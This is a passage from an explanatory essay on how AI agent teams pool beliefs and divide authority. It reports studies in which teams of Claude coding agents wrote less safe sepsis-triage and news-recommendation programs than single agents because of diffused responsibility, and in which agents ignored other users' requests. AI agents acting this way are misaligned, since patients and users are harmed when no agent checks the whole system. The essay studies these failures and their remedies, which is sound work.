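In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, which had a probability of only 0.8⁸ = 0.17 by the second party's beliefs, it turned towards goal 1. The second party's estimate of its own future reward then fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first failure reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had considered failure impossible. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating, though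 neither party in the simulation could do so.

### Agreeing on a plan for incompatible reasons

A and B both like the plan that depends on the lights, but for conflicting reasons. A thinks the lights will probably be on and East is probably open, while B thinks the lights will probably be off and East is probably closed. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives a group no reason to adopt the plan.

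In Mongin's main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want their country's traditional way of life to end, and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and techniques. The rest want to preserve it, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do. Mongin concludes that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge shouldn't rely on its unanimous support. He doesn't conclude that it should refuse, because the conflicting reasons don't settle the question either way. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions another case, in which two countries both choose war because each is confident.

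Agents with a shared payoff disagree only about facts, but their unanimity can still be spurious. Suppose the robots could instead choose a safe option worth 5.5. Both would reject it, because they expect 5.6 and 6.2 from the plan that depends on the lights. An observer who averages the robots' probabilities would see a 0.4 chance that the lights are on and a 0.55 chance that East is open. If the observer also agrees with both robots that the two are independent, the plan is worth only 10 × (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) = 4.9 by the observer's estimate, so the observer would choose the safe option.

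Under the mixed prior, the same plan is worth 5.9, because a good prediction about the lights counts as evidence that the robot is right about the exits too. This makes sense if both predictions come from the same map of the building, but much less if A merely guessed right about the lights.

Logarithmic pooling can make a team reject an option that every member prefers. Suppose there is also a North exit, and the robots can wait for rescue, which is worth 4. A gives East, West and North probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35, while B gives them 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35. Both value going North together at 3.5, so both would rather wait. Linear pooling keeps North at 0.35, but logarithmic pooling raises it to 0.50, which makes going North worth 5, so the team would go North. That would be a good decision if A had evidence against West and B had independent evidence against East. If they had started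 with equal probabilities for all three exits, the combined evidence would raise North to 0.67. But if these were only their priors, the team would have little reason to overrule both members.

Mongin considers counting unanimous preferences only when the members also rank the relevant probabilities and values the same way. He then shows that this restriction can still go wrong. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls, and a tenth of them are white. Two agents each draw a ball in private and put it back. When an observer asks how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two), both answer 0.1.

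Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 0.1, but the true probability is 1. An agent that had drawn a black ball would have said 0.9, so both must have drawn white. Multiplying the evidence would give an even worse answer than pooling, because what one agent's ball implies depends on the color of the other's. If the agents had heard each other's answers, both would have worked out that the two balls were white and changed their answers.

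### Who should have the final say?

Agents can vote instead of pooling their probabilities, but voting ignores how confident each one is. Suppose three robots give East probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. West wins by two votes to one, although the average probability of East is 0.57. Averaging is better if the first robot has good reason to be so confident, while voting limits the harm if it is overconfident. Voting can't settle a disagreement between two agents, because the vote is tied.

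A leader can settle the disagreement. Even a leader with no special knowledge does as well as the coin toss, provided the other robot obeys. Letting one agent decide gives it all the weight, so the team should choose a leader with a good record on similar questions. The leader can also use what the others know if it listens to them before deciding.

A team can also divide authority, so that each agent decides the questions it knows most about. This would have helped the two agents that kept reversing each other's changes to a setting. If only one had been allowed to change it, the team would have lost at most 0.1 from switching instead of 1.2. But dividing authority works badly when the decisions have to match, as when each robot chooses its own exit. It can also leave no agent responsible for problems that arise between the agents' areas.

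An outside arbiter can enforce a decision that one member would rather abandon. But consulting an arbiter takes time, and an arbiter that hears only the agents' conclusions can make the same mistake as the observer with the urn. The arbiter should ask for the agents' evidence, and for predictions the team can check before it has to act.

### A safety lead and a written specification

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when responsibility is divided among agents. Earlier work on Anthropic's alignment blog had found that teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know why, and how to prevent it.

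In the main experiments, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would bring the average to at least $1,445. The other job, recommending news articles that would get many views but include little misinformation, was also impossible to do fully.

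The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in one job and, in the other, the share of recommended news articles that weren't misinformation. A model's safety gap between teams and a single agent on one job was a poor guide to its gap on the other. On the sepsis job, teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent, but the gap was only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

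The table shows how much each change raised the team's safety score, across all five models:

| Change | Sepsis job | News job |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all the agents | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

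The most reliable remedy was to have a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could edit any file, and to have the manager write the specification before dividing up the work. On the news job, the two changes together closed only about two-thirds of the gap, and the safety lead alone made no significant difference.

Other common remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, making every coder responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. When everyone was responsible, each agent could still leave the problem to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in emergencies.

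The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in safety scores between teams and single agents. On the news job they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't control which runs included these behaviors, so the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

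The specification seems to have worked differently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious when writing their own parts. It may also have filled a gap in the instructions, which set two incompatible goals without saying how to trade them off. A higher safety score meant higher costs or fewer views, so these changes moved teams closer to the balance a single agent would choose rather than improving results on both goals.

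In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically questionable clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a specification as well raised it further. All these experiments used Claude models, and none measured whether agents held different beliefs, but they suggest that a leader needs a definite responsibility and the power to act on it. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, merely appointing a chief executive made little difference.

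### Leaders and priorities when agents serve different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested leaders in teams where each agent served a different user, and compared each team with a single agent that served all the users. The agents in each team had no built-in shared goal, so their failures may reflect competing interests as well as poor coordination.

In one environment, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams often failed to act at all. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

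Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. The leaders were told to create as much total value as possible. When they were also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

A leader without such guidance could make things worse. In another environment, four agents each had to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline. In the hardest version, the tests needed 130 minutes on a single machine and the agents had 105, so they had to leave out one fix. The table shows how much of the best possible value they achieved:

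| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a leader | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Written charter, no leader | 81% | 58% |
| Stated priority order, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| Stated order and instruction to drop the last fix, no leader | 83% | 95% |
| Leader, stated order and last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |
| Single agent for all four users | 79% | 79% |

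The charter told agents to treat the four fixes as one release and to agree early on an order, based on value per minute of testing. Agents did better when the release manager gave them the order. The single agent didn't have this order, so the comparison with it isn't entirely fair. The results with a stated order come from only four or five runs each, too few to tell whether a team that knows the order still benefits from a leader.

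A leader also needs to hear from the others before acting. In a third environment, agents placed group orders and bookings, and often completed them before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which an Opus 5 team had failed to honor a request. When only a leader could complete the order, 47% of the reruns succeeded, about the same as the 46% with no change. When the software instead blocked any agent from completing the order until it had read its messages, 73% succeeded.
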